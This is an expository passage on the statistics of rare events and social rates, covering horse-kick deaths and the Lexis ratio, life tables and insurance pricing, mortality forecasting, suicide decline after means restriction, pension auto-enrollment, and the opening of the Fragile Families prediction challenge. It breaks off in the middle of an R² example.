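A rare accident such as a fatal horse kick seems likely to be a matter of pure chance. Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, a student of Lexis, collected the numbers of Prussian soldiers killed this way. The data on Random Services cover 14 army corps from 1875 to 1894. In his account, translated into English in *LaTeX source for Bortkiewicz on horse-kicks*, Bortkiewicz sets aside four corps of unusual make-up. Three of them had 25, 30 and 40 cavalry squadrons instead of the usual 20, so their men were around more horses.

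The other ten corps provide 200 corps-years, in which 122 men died, an average of 0.61. If many people each run a small independent risk, the number of events follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of m, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

For m = 0.61, the probability of no deaths is e^(−0.61), or 0.543, so the expected number of corps-years without a death is 108.7 out of 200. Multiplying 108.7 by 0.61 gives the expected number with one death, multiplying that by 0.61/2 gives the number with two, and so on.

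| Deaths in a corps in one year | Corps-years observed | Corps-years expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 108.7 |
| 1 | 65 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 22 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.1 |

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the average. Here the variance is 0.611 and the average 0.610, so Q is 1.00. The agreement is closer than a perfect Poisson process would usually give.

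It is much weaker evidence that every corps faced the same risk every year. With an average of 0.61 deaths, luck accounts for so much of the variation that large differences in risk could go unseen. If the standard deviation of the true risk across corps-years had been half its average, the expected Q² would have been only 1.15. Since the chance spread of Q² for 200 values is 0.1, the test would have missed this variation about half the time. Lexis had already pointed out that dividing a moderately unstable series into small enough groups brings Q close to 1.

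### Later criticism of the test

The dependence on group size is one reason statisticians stopped relying on Q. A ratio near 1 may mean that the probability is constant or only that the counts are small. It also doesn't establish independence, because a changing rate can widen the spread of a total while some form of control narrows it, leaving Q at 1. Sheynin (2019), in *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The theory of population*, reports that Bortkiewicz counted the test among Lexis's merits in 1904 but that Chuprov later rejected it.

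A high ratio doesn't identify the cause. The excess in the French figures could have come from more theft, stricter policing or a change in what victims reported. MacTutor's *Wilhelm Lexis* quotes the historian Stephen Stigler, who thought that Lexis's models were too simple for interesting applications. Most social series failed to meet the standard the models set, and the models did little to explain why. The calculation survived in other forms. Q² multiplied by one less than the number of years is essentially the chi-square statistic, which researchers still use to compare counts with those expected by chance, and the comparison of two variances became the basis of the analysis of variance.

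### The sexes of Saxon children

The sex ratio at birth passed Lexis's test better than other series, but he was comparing places and periods, not families. Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* questioned whether simple chance formulas also hold within families, while accepting that they fit the overall proportions of the sexes quite well.

In 1889 Arthur Geissler, a doctor in Saxony, published a data set large enough to settle the point. Hjort (2026), in *Overdispersed and Markovian Children*, reanalyzed the first eight children in each of 38,495 Saxon families. Each family had at least one more child, whose sex Geissler left out because parents might have stopped when they got the boy or girl they wanted. Girls made up 48.4% of the children. If each birth had been an independent draw at that rate, about 192 families would have had eight boys and 117 would have had eight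 girls. The actual numbers were 264 and 161.

The variance in the number of girls per family was 1.081 times what chance predicts, or about 1.04 on Lexis's scale. An excess this small would be undetectable in a few hundred families. But when Hjort simulated pure chance with as many families as in the real data, the variance ratio exceeded 1.016 only one time in a hundred.

Two explanations fit about equally well. Couples may differ slightly in their probability of having a girl, with 95% of them between about 40% and 57%. Or all couples may be alike, but each child's sex may depend a little on the previous child's, so that the chance of a girl is 50.8% after a girl and 46.3% after a boy. Geissler's tables give only the number of boys and girls in each family, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right. Hjort also looked at Amish and Mennonite families whose order of births is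 known, and found the dependence on the previous child only just detectable.

Neither explanation would make a national total vary much more. Most families have at most one birth in a given year, and a single birth has the same variance whether couples share one probability or differ around the same average. The excess Lexis found for England as a whole must therefore come mainly from something that shifted many families' chances together, or from errors in the records.

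### Durkheim and the suicide rate as a social fact

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim returned to Buckle's subject in *Suicide* (1897). He observed that a country's suicide rate changes little from year to year, even though different people kill themselves each year. He therefore treated the rate as a fact about the society, to be explained by other social facts rather than by adding up private motives. In his theory, suicide is more common where groups bind their members too weakly. He attributed the higher suicide rates of Protestants to the looser community of their churches. He also thought suicide was more common where sudden change leaves people's desires without limits, and he described the opposite dangers of excessive attachment and excessive control.

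Durkheim's argument from stability has the same weakness as Buckle's. If next year's population contains about the same mixture of risks as this year's, the number of suicides will be about the same without any collective force. Durkheim's comparisons between groups are stronger evidence. Chance can't explain why one large population has a much higher suicide rate than another year after year, so it is reasonable to look for an explanation in differences in social life.

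Jack Douglas, an American sociologist, raised a serious objection in *The Social Meanings of Suicide* (1967): the comparisons depend on how officials classify deaths. Buckle had already conceded that the records were imperfect, especially for drownings, which made up between a third and a half of all recorded suicides and were often hard to tell from accidents. Where a religion strongly condemns suicide, a family has more reason to hide one, and in a close-knit community neighbors may be readier to help. Suppose two groups both have 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year, and officials record 90% of them in one group and 60% in the other. The published rates would be 13.5 and 9, and both could stay steady for decades. Durkheim's theory predicts lower rates in the close-knit communities where concealment is easiest, so the official figures alone can't show how much of the difference is real.

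## Life insurance: pricing deaths without knowing who will die

Deaths are easier to count than suicides, because officials seldom disagree about whether someone has died. Life insurers rely on counts of deaths. They promise to pay a fixed sum when a customer dies, so they need a good estimate of the death rate among their own customers and enough money in reserve for years when the estimate is too low. They don't need to predict which customers will die this year, a much harder task that researchers have since attempted with registry data.

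### Halley's life table

A life table shows how many of a group of newborns are still alive at each age. London's bills of mortality were a poor basis for such a table because they left out ages at death. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records from Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland) in *An Estimate of the Degrees of the Mortality of Mankind*. These gave the age of everyone who died there from 1687 to 1691. The city averaged 1,238 births a year. About 348 infants died before their first birthday and another 198 children before their sixth, leaving 692. Halley continued this way to estimate how many people of each age were living in the city, 34,000 in all. The method assumes constant births and little migration, which is one reason he preferred Breslau to London.

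About six people a year died at each age from 9 to 25, except in the mid-teens, when the figure dropped to between two and three and a half. Halley attributed the drop to chance and expected twenty years of records to smooth the table. He was probably only partly right. Six deaths a year make 30 over five years, and chance would typically move that total by five or six. Two a year make only 10, so the risk may really have been lower in the mid-teens.

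Of 567 people aged 25 in the table, 560 were alive a year later, so the odds of surviving the year were 80 to 1. Halley thought the price of insurance should follow such odds, which he put at 100 to 1 for a man of 20 and 38 to 1 for a man of 50. (His own table implies about 30 to 1 at 50.) He also priced life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until a person dies. If l(x) people are alive at age x and the interest rate is 6%, the fair price of £1 a year is the sum, over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

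[l(x + t) / l(x)] / 1.06^t

Each term is the chance of living to collect a payment, multiplied by what that payment is worth today. The price came to £13.44 for a child of ten, £9.21 at age 50 and £5.32 at 70. The English government was then selling life annuities for £7, about half the price calculated for a ten-year-old.

### The Equitable

In 1756 James Dodson calculated insurance premiums for each age using London burial records from 1728 to 1750, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries. His tables became the basis of the Society for Equitable Assurances on Lives and Survivorships, which opened in 1762 and by 1800 provided half of Britain's life cover. A customer could pay the same premium every year for life. Young customers paid more than their current risk justified, and the society invested the excess to pay claims when those customers were old.

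Dodson's table greatly overstated deaths among the members. In 1776 the society's actuary, William Morgan, compared future premiums with expected claims and found a surplus of nearly £30,000, according to *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*. The society cut premiums by a tenth. In the 1780s it switched to a table that Richard Price had made from deaths in Northampton, at first adding 15% to the premiums so that its income would not fall too suddenly. The surplus kept growing. By the mid-1790s the society had doubled the sums it had promised to people who joined before 1771, while keeping part of the surplus for years of higher mortality.

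Even the Northampton table predicted too many deaths. *On the Nature of the Function* (1825), by the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, cites Morgan's figures showing that members in their twenties died at half the table's rate, and those between 60 and 80 at four-fifths of it. One reason is that the society chose its members. *Assessing the genealogical value of a potential new source* (Bowsher, 2019) describes rules that required applicants to declare their age, health and occupation, then wait eight days while the society made inquiries.

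### When buyers know more than the table

From 1808 the British government used the same Northampton table to sell life annuities. When customers live longer than the table predicts, an insurer gains because it collects premiums for longer, but a seller of annuities loses because it has to make payments for longer. Hansard records a member telling the Commons in 1828 that "whatever was gain to the Insurance office was loss to the country".

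Annuities also attract people who expect to live long, which economists call adverse selection. Rothschild (2007), in *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets*, estimated that men on whose lives buyers took out annuities before 1826 would live 0.6 years longer than the table predicted, and women 1.5 years longer. Some of this gap had other causes. The table combined the sexes, so it understated how long women would live. Another speaker in the 1828 debate also said that Britain's yearly death rate had fallen from one in 40 to one in 56 over four decades.

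Speculators provide clearer evidence, because the rules let a buyer name anyone as the person whose lifespan determined how long the payments lasted. In 1829 the government adopted new tables, which its actuary John Finlaison had based on the deaths of earlier annuitants. Speculators reportedly searched the countryside for vigorous old men and paid local surgeons to keep them healthy. On average, the 34 men they named at ages 85 to 92 lived almost twice as long after being named as the new table predicted, a difference of 1.7 years. Among people the government had not identified as speculators' choices, men outlived the table's predictions by about one year and women by four months.

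In theory, such selection can destroy a market. Each price rise drives away the less healthy buyers, so the seller has to raise the price again for those who remain. This doesn't seem to have happened here, at least for women, since sales on their lives fell only from about 268 a year to 241 after the price went up.

### Gompertz's law

Gompertz also looked for a formula behind the tables. He supposed that in equal stretches of time people lose equal proportions of their remaining power to resist death, and he found that this fitted several published tables over long parts of adult life. In modern notation, his law is

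μ(x) = B·exp(cx)

Here μ(x) is the yearly death rate at age x, B sets the general level and c sets how fast the rate rises with age. The rate doubles every (ln 2)/c years. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) describes a comparison of India, Mexico, Sweden and the United States at dates between 1900 and 1950, in which the rate doubled about every eight years after age 40. That makes c about 0.087, so the risk rises by about 9% each year and is about 32 times as high at 80 as at 40.

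The risk of death rose more slowly in Gompertz's own tables. The constants he fitted to a table for the city of Carlisle imply that the risk took about 24 years to double between ages 10 and 60, and 11 years between 60 and 100. Much of the difference probably comes from diseases and accidents that killed young and old alike. Gompertz had already distinguished deaths by chance from deaths by deterioration, and a later version of the law adds a constant risk that is the same at every age. When this constant is large, it hides the exponential rise until old age. The law fails in childhood, and perhaps at the highest ages too. In the Carlisle table, about a quarter of the survivors died every year from age 92 to 99.

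Hardship can raise death rates without changing how fast they rise with age. Australians in Japanese prison camps in 1945 died at much higher rates than civilians at home, but in both groups the rate rose with age at about the same pace. If the death rate doubles with every eight years of age, raising everyone's risk by 15% has the same effect as making everyone 1.6 years older.

### What a safety margin covers

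Suppose an insurer sells 100,000 one-year policies, each paying $100,000, to people with a 0.2% risk of dying that year. It should expect 200 deaths and $20 million in claims, or $200 per policy before expenses. If deaths are independent, the standard deviation is 14 deaths. A premium of $242 would cover 242 deaths, three standard deviations above the average, and would fall short about once in 600 years.

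Now suppose that an epidemic raises everyone's risk by 15%. The table compares the cost of this shock with the margin for chance.

| Policies | Expected deaths | Margin for chance (deaths) | Margin per policy | Extra deaths from the shock | Cost of shock per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 42 | $42 | 30 | $30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 134 | $13 | 300 | $30 |
| 10,000,000 | 20,000 | 424 | $4 | 3,000 | $30 |

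The smallest insurer's margin for chance would be enough about four times in five. An insurer that charged only the $4 margin on ten million policies would fall short by about $260 million. Selling more policies can't solve the problem, because each one adds another $30 of expected claims. The insurer needs capital or a second business, such as annuities, that gains when people die sooner.

European rules require insurers to hold capital for such shocks. Under the *Mortality risk sub-module* of EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, they must hold enough to absorb the loss from a permanent 15% rise in death rates. EIOPA's *Life-catastrophe risk sub-module* separately covers a twelve-month rise of 0.15 percentage points, or 150 extra deaths per 100,000 customers. That increases the risk of death by 75% for people whose risk was 0.2%, but by only 7.5% for people whose risk was 2%.

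### Forecasting the death rate

A policy may last for decades, so insurers also need to forecast how death rates will change. In 1992 the demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter proposed a model that many forecasters still build on:

log m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t)

Here m(x, t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over the years in the data. The index k(t) summarizes mortality in year t, and b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to changes in the index. If b is 0.02 at age 40 and 0.01 at age 85, a fall of 1 in the index lowers the death rate by about 2% at 40 and 1% at 85.

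A standard matrix calculation finds the index and sensitivities that account for as much of the past variation as possible. As *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates* (2025) explains, the original method then forecasts only the index, as a random walk. Each year's value is the previous one plus the average past change and a random step. The random steps accumulate, so the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the number of years ahead. Like an epidemic, each random step affects many people's risk of death at once.

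The model assumes that the past trend will continue and that death rates at different ages will keep changing together in fixed proportions. A pandemic can break both assumptions. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) fitted a model of this family to French data from 1990 to 2019 and used it to forecast weekly death rates for 2020 to 2024. The forecasts used the actual temperatures and flu levels from those years to isolate the effect of COVID-19. In the three regions shown, women's death rates were clearly outside the forecasts' 95% range during the severe waves. After 2022, they were still outside it at ages 70 to 74.

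### The COVID-19 years

Excess deaths are the number observed minus a forecast of how many would have occurred without the shock. The result therefore depends partly on the forecasting model, as *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* (2025) points out, but the excess among insured Americans was too large for the choice of model to matter much.

Group life insurance covers workers through their employers. Munich Re reports that the number of claims from April 2020 to March 2021 was 19.6% above the baseline. Chance would typically move a total of 100,000 claims by only 0.3%. The Society of Actuaries' *COVID-19's Impact on Mortality in the United States*, which draws on 20 of the largest group insurers, found an excess in each of those twelve months. The excess then fell to 6.8% in the second quarter of 2021, but rose to 25% by the fourth quarter and was 20% in early 2022,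 according to ThinkAdvisor's *COVID-19 Kept U.S. Q1 Group Life Death Claims High* (2022).

Deaths at first rose by a smaller percentage among insured workers than in the country as a whole. ThinkAdvisor (2020) reports 12.9% excess deaths among insured workers between April and August 2020, compared with 21.9% in the US population. An insurer that applied the national percentage to its group policies would have expected far too many extra claims.

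Total US death benefits rose 15.4% in 2020 to more than $90 billion, according to the insurers' trade association, ACLI (2021). This was the largest yearly increase since the influenza of 1918, when the rise was 40.9%, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. Benefits rose another 10.8% in 2021 (ACLI, 2022). Dollar figures exaggerate the increase in deaths. The dollar amount of group claims in the first pandemic year was 27.3% above the baseline, partly because salaries and policies had grown.

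The extra benefits in 2020 came to about $12 billion. The industry held $8.2 trillion in assets, although it also needed those assets for annuities and future claims. For customers with a 0.2% yearly risk of death, a 20% rise in deaths adds 0.04 percentage points to that risk, about a quarter of the European catastrophe shock. The same rise would exceed that shock for older customers with a yearly risk above 0.75%.

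It is harder to say whether mortality has returned to its earlier trend. England had its lowest recorded rate of avoidable deaths in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *England Records Lowest Avoidable Death Rate Despite Wide Deprivation Gap* (2026). These are deaths before age 75 that timely health care or public health measures could have prevented, and they made up only about a fifth of all deaths in England. A record low is also weak evidence of a return to trend, because a rate that normally falls can hit a record low while still above its earlier trend.

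*The long shadow of pandemic* (2026) projects that US life expectancy at age 35 will rise by 0.10 years annually until 2030, using data up to 2023 and a model in which the pandemic's effect on death rates fades gradually. This rate is close to the 2000 to 2019 average of 0.12 and well above the 2010 to 2019 average of 0.03. After 2030 the projected gain falls to about 0.06 years annually, so some of the faster improvement before then is probably recovery from the pandemic.

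## Two changes that moved national rates: household gas and pension defaults

Insurers mostly take death rates as given and set prices to match. Sometimes, though, a government or a company changes the conditions behind a rate, on purpose or by accident. Examples include Britain's switch to non-toxic household gas in the 1960s and 1970s and the automatic enrollment of workers in pension plans. Both changes applied to large groups and didn't rely on predictions about individuals. Suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third after the gas change. Automatic enrollment brought far more people into pension plans, but the long-run gain in saving seems to be much smaller than the jump in membership suggests.

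### Britain's gas supply

British homes used to burn poisonous gas made from coal. Suppliers gradually removed the toxic component and later replaced coal gas with natural gas. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that household gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. By 1975 it accounted for almost none, and annual suicides had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693. Nobody had expected this fall, and suicides were still increasing in most other European countries.

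If the deaths were independent, chance would typically make two yearly totals of this size differ by about 100. The actual difference was 2,021, so some common cause must have contributed. The evidence that it was the gas supply is observational, because no randomly chosen part of the country kept the old gas for comparison.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, broke down the totals by method, age and sex to test the explanation. Gas suicides fell markedly in every age and sex group as the gas supply changed, while suicides by other means generally rose. This counts against the rival explanations of better psychiatric services and the work of voluntary agencies, because either should have reduced suicides by every method.

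A change in record-keeping might also explain the fall in suicides. A new international classification of causes of death came into use during the period, and officials might have begun to record some suicides as accidents. Kreitman examined the new classification and the figures for accidental deaths, and still concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely. The economy is also an unlikely explanation, because unemployment rose in these years and would more plausibly have raised the suicide rate than lowered it.

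*Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) later reanalyzed the figures for 1950 to 1975 and attributed the 1960s decline in suicide only partly to the gas supply.

### Whether people turned to other means

If everyone who would have died by gas had died by another means, the total number of suicides would not have changed. The published figures give a rough limit on this substitution. In 1963, about 2,290 suicides involved gas and 3,430 did not. In 1975, there were 3,693 suicides, nearly all by other means, so suicides without gas had risen by about 265. Even if all of these extra deaths were substitutions, they offset only about 12% of the fall in gas suicides, and population growth would account for some of them.

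A forecaster in 1963 could have used the same kind of subtraction Poisson used for the jury rule of 1831. Subtracting the gas deaths from the total gives a forecast of 3,430, about 7% too low.

The same method would have failed badly in Scotland. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, reports that Scottish suicides involving gas fell from 4.21 per 100,000 people in 1962 to 0.21 in 1975, but the overall suicide rate fell only from 9.10 to 8.16. Subtracting the 1962 gas rate from that year's overall rate would have predicted 4.9. Suicides by other means rose by about 3.1 per 100,000, which offset roughly three-quarters of the reduction in gas suicides.

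To explain this discrepancy, Clarke and Mayhew argue in a second paper, *Crime as Opportunity*, that suicides by other means were rising in Scotland and the Netherlands during the gas change for unrelated reasons, and that this rise hid the benefit. National totals can't settle the matter, because substitution and an unrelated increase would both appear as more deaths by other means. The difference between the two countries gives their view some support. Gas accounted for a similar share of suicides in each, so if the loss of one means regularly led people to another, the offset should have been similar. It was 12% in one and about 75% in the other, which suggests that something else was happening in Scotland.

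Some substitution probably did occur. Kreitman saw signs of a compensating rise in certain groups. Gunnell and colleagues found that in women and younger men, an increase in deaths by one other method partly offset the fall, while deaths by the remaining methods did not immediately increase. The rise in older men was modest. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, which cites the British case as a model, therefore overstates the case when it says the decline came without any compensating increase.

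Overall suicide rates could still rise after the change in household gas. In Northern Ireland the overall rate fell until 1973, but by 1988 it was 79% higher than in 1964, although suicides involving household gas had disappeared. The region had gone through years of civil conflict in between.

Clarke and Mayhew concluded that suicide depends on opportunity as well as motive, so reducing the opportunity can save people even when the motive is strong. Suicidal crises often pass, and many people who survive one don't later die by suicide. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Buckle's claim that society requires a certain number of suicides every year. When the gas supplied to British kitchens changed, the number fell within a few years, without any visible change in the national character or in people's reasons for despair.

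### Pesticide restrictions in Sri Lanka

The change in household gas happened for reasons of energy supply, whereas Sri Lanka restricted dangerous pesticides partly to prevent suicide. It did so in several steps, so researchers can study more than one change. The country's suicide rate fell by half over two decades of restrictions, before further bans took effect in stages between 2008 and 2011.

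*Suicide prevention through means restriction* uses police records to evaluate that later round. Between 2011 and 2015, the overall suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000. The rate of suicides involving pesticides fell from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate for all other suicides rose from 9.9 to 10.1, offsetting about 5% of that drop.

Because rates might have been falling anyway, the evaluation also compares the later figures with a projection of the trend from 2001 to 2010. It uses a negative binomial model, which is similar to a Poisson model but allows for the extra year-to-year variation that Lexis found in most social series. In 2015 there were about 937 fewer pesticide suicides than projected, with a 95% confidence interval from 574 to 1,389. The result was similar when the researchers moved the assumed start of the effect to 2008 or 2012.

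In *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024) studied 79,780 patients admitted to hospital after harming themselves. After bans on highly hazardous products, pesticides' share of these admissions fell by 18%, and the proportion of pesticide patients who died fell by 67%. So most of the benefit seems to have come from more people surviving, not from fewer people harming themselves.

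The effect depended on which pesticides were banned. Bans on less toxic products did not reduce admissions, and a larger proportion of patients died afterwards. The number of products banned can therefore be a misleading measure of a policy's success.

The benefits also differed between groups. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* credits the bans with contributing to large falls in suicide among young men and older women, with limited switching to other methods. Young women still had the highest rate of any female age group, and the study suggests they may need other kinds of help as well.

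### The evidence from other countries

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies in 32 countries. In the better studies of pesticide bans, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% and overall suicide rates by 7% to 45%. Bans worked better than licensing rules.

The evidence on household gas is more mixed. In all 13 countries with usable figures, suicides involving gas fell after the supply became safer. Suicides by other means rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not change in three. England and Wales was one of the eight, but its overall suicide rate fell by 33% between 1962–1963 and 1970–1971, according to the systematic review of poison restrictions. The evidence on firearm restrictions suggests small reductions but has serious weaknesses.

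Substitution is also a concern when a measure protects only one place, because people may go elsewhere. One review of barriers at high-risk sites found 86% fewer deaths at the protected sites and 44% more at sites nearby. The nearby sites had fewer deaths to begin with, and the increase there did not cancel the reduction at the protected sites. Another analysis, of seven studies, estimated a 46% rise elsewhere that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so the result is compatible with no displacement or a good deal of it.

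Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not published a plan in advance or explained which studies they left out. Almost all the underlying studies were observational. Apart from the pesticide studies, they came from richer countries, so the results may not apply to poorer ones.

### Automatic enrollment

Under automatic enrollment, an employer puts workers into a pension plan unless they opt out, whereas under the older arrangement they had to sign up. Workers have the same options either way, and the only difference is what happens to someone who does nothing.

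The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the best-known early study in 2001. Fifteen months after one large US company introduced automatic enrollment, participation had risen by 48 percentage points among new employees. Across the whole company it had risen by 11 points, according to a later paper by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. The company-wide increase was smaller because most staff had joined before the change.

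Britain introduced automatic enrollment in workplace pensions in 2012. It covers employees aged between 22 and the State Pension age who earn more than £10,000 a year, as the Department for Work and Pensions (2025) explains in *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees*. When it began, just over 40% of eligible private-sector employees were saving in a workplace pension. By 2024 the share was 89%, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies in *Automatic enrolment*.

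In 2025, 90% of eligible employees, or 22.6 million people, were saving in a workplace pension, as Pensions Age reports in *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*. About 11% to 12% of new savers opted out, compared with 8% to 10% a year earlier. DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026) describes the numbers who opt out or stop saving as still low relative to the eligible population. No ordinary trend would double participation in twelve years, so the default almost certainly caused most of the increase.

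The amount saved rose less steeply. Eligible employees and their employers put £166.1 billion into workplace pensions in 2025, including tax relief, 62% more than in 2012 after inflation. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because wages rose while the £10,000 threshold stayed frozen, making more people eligible. Participation also does not guarantee an adequate pension. The government's Pensions Commission estimates that 15 million people of working age are saving too little for retirement.

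### The long-run effect on saving

The amount of money left after decades of changing jobs matters most to a future retiree. Choi, Laibson and colleagues tried to measure this in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), 23 years after Madrian and Shea's study, using the records of nine US firms. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each firm introduced an automatic policy with 55,937 hired in the year before.

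Four of the firms introduced automatic enrollment alone. Two already had it and added automatic increases, which raise a worker's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless the worker declines. Three firms introduced both together.

Investment returns vary from year to year and would have swamped the effect, so the researchers assumed that everyone earned 5% a year. Let b(t) be a worker's balance after month t, as a fraction of annual pay. It grows according to

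b(t) = 1.05^(1/12) · b(t − 1) + c(t) · [1 + m(t) · v] / 12

Here c(t) is the worker's contribution rate, m(t) is the rate at which the employer matches it, and v is the share of the employer's money that the worker can keep on leaving. Many employers let workers keep this money only after several years of service. When a worker leaves, the researchers subtract the proportion that people with similar balances withdrew in cash. They then convert the remaining balance b(T), after T months, into the steady contribution rate that would have produced it without an employer match or withdrawals:

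c* = 12 · b(T) · (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

Suppose a firm automatically enrolls a worker earning $30,000 at a rate of 3%, and the worker leaves after two years, too early to keep any of the employer's contributions. The balance is about $1,890. Automatically enrolled workers who left with between $1,000 and $5,000 withdrew 49% of it on average, so the equivalent rate falls to 1.5%. If the worker leaves after six months, the balance is only about $455. Employers could close accounts under $1,000 without the worker's consent and send a check, and 95% of the money in such accounts left the pension system. That puts the equivalent rate below 0.2%, although the worker counted as a participant throughout.

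The table shows the estimated gain in saving as the researchers added complications one after another. The figures are percentage points of pay, adjusted for age, sex, salary and length of service.

| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrollment | Automatic increases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's behavior, projected forward | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
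| Employer money that leavers forfeit | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Withdrawals account for more than half of the reduction for automatic enrollment alone. Across the nine firms, workers took out an average of 42% of their balances in cash when they left. The rate was 8.5 percentage points higher among those subject to the automatic policies, mainly because more of them left with small balances.

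The fall from 2.20 to 1.84 reflects people who would have joined later. Workers hired before the change started with lower contributions but raised them faster, so the gap between the groups narrowed. People were also less passive than assumed in earlier models. At the firms with automatic enrollment, about half of those who stayed five years changed their contribution rate at least twice after the first few months.

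Turnover weakens the policies. Between 43% and 90% of workers left within five years, depending on the firm and the hiring year. Some left before the default took effect, and many forfeited employer money. Those with automatic increases would start again at the lowest rate if their new employer had the same kind of plan.

Opting out weakened the automatic increases in contributions most. An influential earlier study had found that about 85% of workers accepted them, but for most plans it could count only the workers who opted out before the first increase was due. Across 21 firms with records of the actual increases, only 43% of workers accepted on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Even those who accepted often seem to have raised their contributions about as much as they would have anyway. Acceptance is higher, around 60%, in plans run by the investment company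 Vanguard. Using Vanguard's rates raises the estimated effect of automatic increases from 0.2% to 0.9% of pay, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of firms.

Automatic enrollment can raise participation a lot while adding little to saving. One company enrolled new workers at 2% of pay, and the share contributing in the fourth month was 72 percentage points higher than among workers hired a year earlier, but the long-run gain in saving was 0.17% of pay. Another company set the default at 5%, and the average gain was close to zero, partly because workers there already tended to save a lot. Some who would have chosen a higher rate apparently stayed at the default.

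Averages also don't show who gained. At the firms with automatic enrollment alone, the policy cut the share of workers who saved nothing by 25 percentage points before subtracting forfeited employer money and withdrawals, and by 12 points after. A gain of 0.62% of pay is about a fifth of what the comparison group saved. That is modest, but worth having for a policy that costs very little.

Nine firms are a small sample, and Choi and colleagues warn that a more representative sample could give quite a different answer. They also had to assume that workers would behave the same way in every later job, under the same kind of plan. Some of their other choices probably make the estimates too high. For example, they treat money that workers moved to another retirement account as saved for good, although some of those workers would have withdrawn it later.

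The results apply best to the United States, where people who leave a job can usually withdraw their savings if they pay tax and often a penalty. British savers generally can't withdraw their pensions until their mid-fifties, so Britain mostly avoids the largest source of loss in the table. Other offsets are still possible, such as borrowing. Choi and colleagues cite a large study that found extra unsecured debt canceled about 20% of the pension saving created by automatic enrollment.

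### Why one effect lasted better than the other

Neither change required anyone to know who would respond. Gas suppliers could not have identified the people whose lives the new supply would save, and nobody can name them now. An employer can change its pension default without knowing which workers would otherwise not have signed up.

Knowing what kind of people respond, however, helps to forecast the lasting effect. Automatic enrollment most influences workers with little desire to save, who may be especially likely to spend the money when they can. The average first-year effect therefore overestimates the effect in later years. In England and Wales, roughly 88% of the reduction in gas suicides still showed up in the national suicide total twelve years later. At the four firms with automatic enrollment alone, only 28% of the gain projected from the first year remained after five years, once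 contributions, forfeited employer money and withdrawals were counted.

The gas change worked without people's continued cooperation, because households couldn't return to the old supply, even by moving. A pension default affects retirement only if the worker stays in the plan, keeps contributing and leaves the money alone through every change of job, and workers can undo it at any of these points.

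The two cases also differ in what officials counted. Deaths were the outcome that mattered, though the classification of some was uncertain. Pension participation is a proxy metric, a quickly measured number that stands in for the real goal of having enough money in old age. When workers had to sign up, participation was a fairly good sign that they intended to save. Automatic enrollment raised the rate partly by adding people who had formed no such intention, so participation became a poorer guide to saving. This problem is related to Goodhart's law about measures that become targets.

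Choi and colleagues suggest making old balances harder to withdraw and letting a worker's contribution rate carry over to the next job. Employers and governments could make both changes for everyone at once, again without predicting who would otherwise have spent the money.

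## The Fragile Families Challenge: trying to predict single lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how accurately researchers can forecast individual outcomes, something neither the gas change nor automatic enrollment required. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe how 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's first nine years to predict how each child and family would be doing when the child was 15.

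The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned parents when the child was born and again at ages one, three, five and nine. They also visited homes, tested children's vocabulary and reading, and eventually questioned teachers and the children.

The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. They had to predict six outcomes: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken job training.

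The teams also received the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, so that they could look for patterns. The organizers held back the outcomes for the other half, using some to rank entries on a public leaderboard between March and August 2017 and the rest for a final scoring. Since every team had the same data and task, poor results are hard to blame on one team's choice of method.

### Scoring predictions on held-out families

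A model with more variables than families can match every outcome in its training data by fitting accidents, and still be useless for anyone else. The organizers therefore scored each entry on the held-out families:

R² = 1 − [sum of (actual − predicted)²] / [sum of (actual − training average)²]

Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting the training average for everyone scores 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative score.

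Suppose the average GPA in the training data is 3.0, and there are four held-out children.

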